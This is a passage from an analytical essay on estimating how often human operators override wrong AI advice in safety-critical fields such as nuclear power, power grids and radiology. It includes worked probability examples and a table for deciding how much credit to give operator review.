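The content of the rules is probably a more important cause. The rules don't require a rate of correct override, so a developer gains little by estimating one. The NRC, by contrast, uses risk assessments to judge licence changes, operating incidents and inspection findings, and those assessments are incomplete if an error probability is missing. Similarly, in aviation, nobody could estimate the risk of collision without a model of the pilot. This explanation fits both of the main exceptions, but it rests only on a comparison between industries, which also differ in their budgets and in how bad an accident can be.

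Missing data is a less convincing explanation. Few workplaces record the advice, the response and the outcome together, as radar does for collision warnings. But nuclear engineers have very few real accidents to learn from, and they still wrote models using simulators, data from similar tasks and expert judgement. In an older NRC report, operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks in simulator examinations (1.1 percent). The report warned against drawing direct conclusions about real accidents. Even so, a hospital that gave its radiologists a similar examination with the AI switched on would know more than most hospitals now do about how their radiologists use AI advice.

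People also vary, and so do the choices open to them. In the simulator studies, crews took different routes through the same procedures and divided the work differently. Power-grid engineers are even harder to predict. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can reconnect parts of the grid, change which plants generate, limit consumption or use batteries, and how they search for a solution using experience and manual simulation. A table with a probability for each possible action, like the one for pilots, would not work there. An analyst could still predict something coarser, such as whether the engineer will act before a line overloads. Analysts should respond to this variation by reporting a range rather than reporting nothing.

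Software updates are a more serious problem for AI advice than for a reactor's gauges, because adherence depends partly on how good the advice has been. Some proposed systems would change constantly. For example, the grid assistant that Mussi and colleagues describe should learn continuously from operators' feedback while they are getting used to it, so an estimate could be out of date before the measurements are finished. HRA partly avoids this problem by tying its numbers to conditions, such as time pressure or competing signals, which can stay the same when the software changes. A developer could do the same. If an update doesn't change the screen, an old estimate of how often operators miss a pop-up may still hold, and only the override rates need measuring again.

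Fear of legal liability is the hardest cause to confirm. If a developer writes that operators will accept 40 percent of wrong recommendations, a future claimant could use that estimate as evidence. The worry is reasonable, but no study seems to have shown that it has stopped anyone from writing a model. In the jury experiments described earlier, known error rates helped the defendant, although these were the AI's errors rather than operators' and the defendant was a doctor. Leaving the estimate out doesn't remove the risk either, as investigators still examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots after the 737 MAX crashes.

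Another obstacle is a shortage of skill. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026), an industry guide, warns that the methods may seem straightforward but take significant expertise to apply credibly. The disagreements between experienced teams in the simulator studies support this. A small medical-software company is unlikely to employ anyone who has done such an analysis.

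### Does a probability hide the operator's expertise?

Some researchers would object to a formal model even if it were easy to write, because they think it misdescribes how experts work. Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people decide on the job. Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. The commanders recognised a type of situation, thought of a familiar response, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Resilience engineering, associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, is the study of how people keep complex systems running by adjusting to conditions the designers didn't foresee.

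On this view, a statement such as "operators accept 20 percent of wrong advice" may not describe any actual situation. Operators might recognise one kind of error nearly every time and another almost never, so the average would depend on the mix of cases and would not show what the operators had noticed. A model that counts every departure from the procedure as an error can also do harm, because managers may then suppress the judgement that keeps the plant safe.

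In the international simulator study, for example, crews had to start feed and bleed when the water level in two of three steam generators fell below 12 percent. In the harder version of the scenario, two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12 percent, even when the generators were empty, so a crew that followed the criterion literally would never have started. Nearly all the analysts predicted that more than 10 percent of crews would fail to start feed and bleed before the generators ran dry, and many of their estimates were still too low.

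But the crews that missed this deadline started feed and bleed soon afterwards. None of the ten crews observed missed a second deadline, 25 minutes after the generators ran dry. The analysts had assumed that a first failure would not make a second one less likely. Here it may have done so, perhaps because the crews had more cues as well as more time. A single probability of missing the first deadline would not have captured their recovery.

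The same research also gives reasons to doubt the objection. Some operators seemed to cope with difficult situations by following procedures word for word, and others waited to act until conditions had worsened enough to meet a written criterion. Experts don't always adapt, and a safety assessor needs to know how often they don't. Recognition also depends on experience. A clinician may have seen thousands of patients but used a new AI adviser for only a week, which is too short to learn what its mistakes look like.

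Formal models are also compatible with expert recognition. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a framework by Greitzer and colleagues that models how grid operators respond to cues and use mental simulation to anticipate control actions. Few developers will build anything so ambitious, but a much simpler model can be useful if they claim less for it. For example, writing "the crew starts feed and bleed at 12 percent" invites someone to ask what happens if the gauges stick, which exposes an assumption before anyone has estimated a probability.

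A simple model can also put an upper limit on a risk. Suppose an adviser recommends something harmful once in 10,000 uses, and an independent safety system prevents the harm 99 times out of 100. Even if operators follow every bad recommendation, harm occurs only once in a million uses. This calculation needs no model of operator psychology, but the safety system must be independent of the adviser, because one broken sensor could both mislead the adviser and disable the protection.

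### How much safety the AI adds

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* proposes measuring how much safety an AI adds. It responds to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Suppose a researcher alone misses 20 percent of hazards and the AI misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time, so even this mediocre AI could prevent most of the researcher's misses.

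The paper recommends modelling adherence and joint errors, but this calculation includes neither. It assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and that the two miss hazards independently. A fuller version is

hazards missed = m × q + (1 − m) × r × (1 − a),

where m is the share of hazards that the AI misses and q is the share of those that the operator misses too. Among the hazards that the AI does detect, r is the share that the operator would have missed without a warning, and a is the probability that the operator acts on a warning about one of them. Each row of this invented example adds one complication to the row above:

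| Assumption | Hazards missed | Gain over no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | – |
| Independent errors, and operators act on every correct warning | 6% | 14 |
| Operators act on only 60% of the warnings they need | 11.6% | 8.4 |
| Shared blind spots: operators miss 40% of the hazards that the AI misses | 15.2% | 4.8 |
| Operators look less carefully when there is no warning, and miss 60% of those hazards | 21.2% | −1.2 |

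The last row is not far-fetched, since the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study also missed more unmarked cancers when they had AI prompts.

The paper argues that human and AI errors are largely unrelated because software doesn't get tired or distracted. This is fair for lapses of attention, but a blurred scan can mislead both the human and the AI. The paper also calculates that a tired researcher who misses half of all hazards would gain 35 percentage points from the same AI, although tired people may be the least likely to check a warning properly. It treats false warnings as a minor inconvenience, which understates the harm when one can lead to surgery or a plant shutdown. The proposal is an argument without new data, and it is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, since a developer who reports only the AI's accuracy supplies m but not q, r and a.

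### Choosing how much to write

How detailed an operator model needs to be depends on how much the safety case relies on the operator. Let w be how often the advice is wrong in a way that causes harm if the operator follows it, and let t be the highest rate of harm that the assessor will tolerate. If overriding the advice avoids the harm, operators have to override at least

1 − t/w

of these wrong recommendations. For example, if the advice is harmful once in 200 uses and the limit is once in 1,000, operators have to catch 80 percent.

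Before estimating whether they will, the assessor should check that they have time, as in the specification for the alarm adviser. If operators can't receive and weigh the advice before what Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide", no behavioural model will help. With that settled, the choice is as follows:

| Situation | What to write |
|---|---|
| The harm is tolerable even if operators follow all the wrong advice (w is no higher than t). | A written assumption, with the calculation behind it |
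| Operators have to catch some errors, and even a pessimistic estimate of their override rate is high enough. | A bounded estimate, with evidence for the pessimistic figure |
| The plausible override rates include some that are too low, and there is enough data to narrow them down. | A full behavioural model, tested on responses that the developer did not use to build it |
| The plausible rates include some that are too low, and there is no such data, or operators have too little time. | No credit for the operator. Add an independent safeguard, restrict the use, or don't deploy the system. |

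In the example, an estimate of 85 to 95 percent would be enough, but 60 to 95 percent would not. The required rate also determines how much data the developer needs. If operators catch 14 out of 14 independent errors in a realistic test, the developer can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 80 percent. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence would take 299 out of 299. When a safety case needs operators to be that reliable, adding another safeguard is probably cheaper than proving their reliability.

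The NRC already focuses its effort in a similar way. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) explains that, under the agency's design guidance, designers identify the important human actions, then make errors in them less likely and easier to detect and correct.

One product may need a more detailed operator model for some errors than for others. For the haemorrhage detector, a bounded estimate might be enough for false marks, since the Moscow radiologists rejected nearly all of them. Unmarked bleeds are harder to handle this way, because the range from the earlier calculation is so wide that whether a hospital should use the detector at all depends on where the true value falls within it. Until that range is narrowed, the hospital shouldn't count "radiologist reviews all images" as a proven safeguard.
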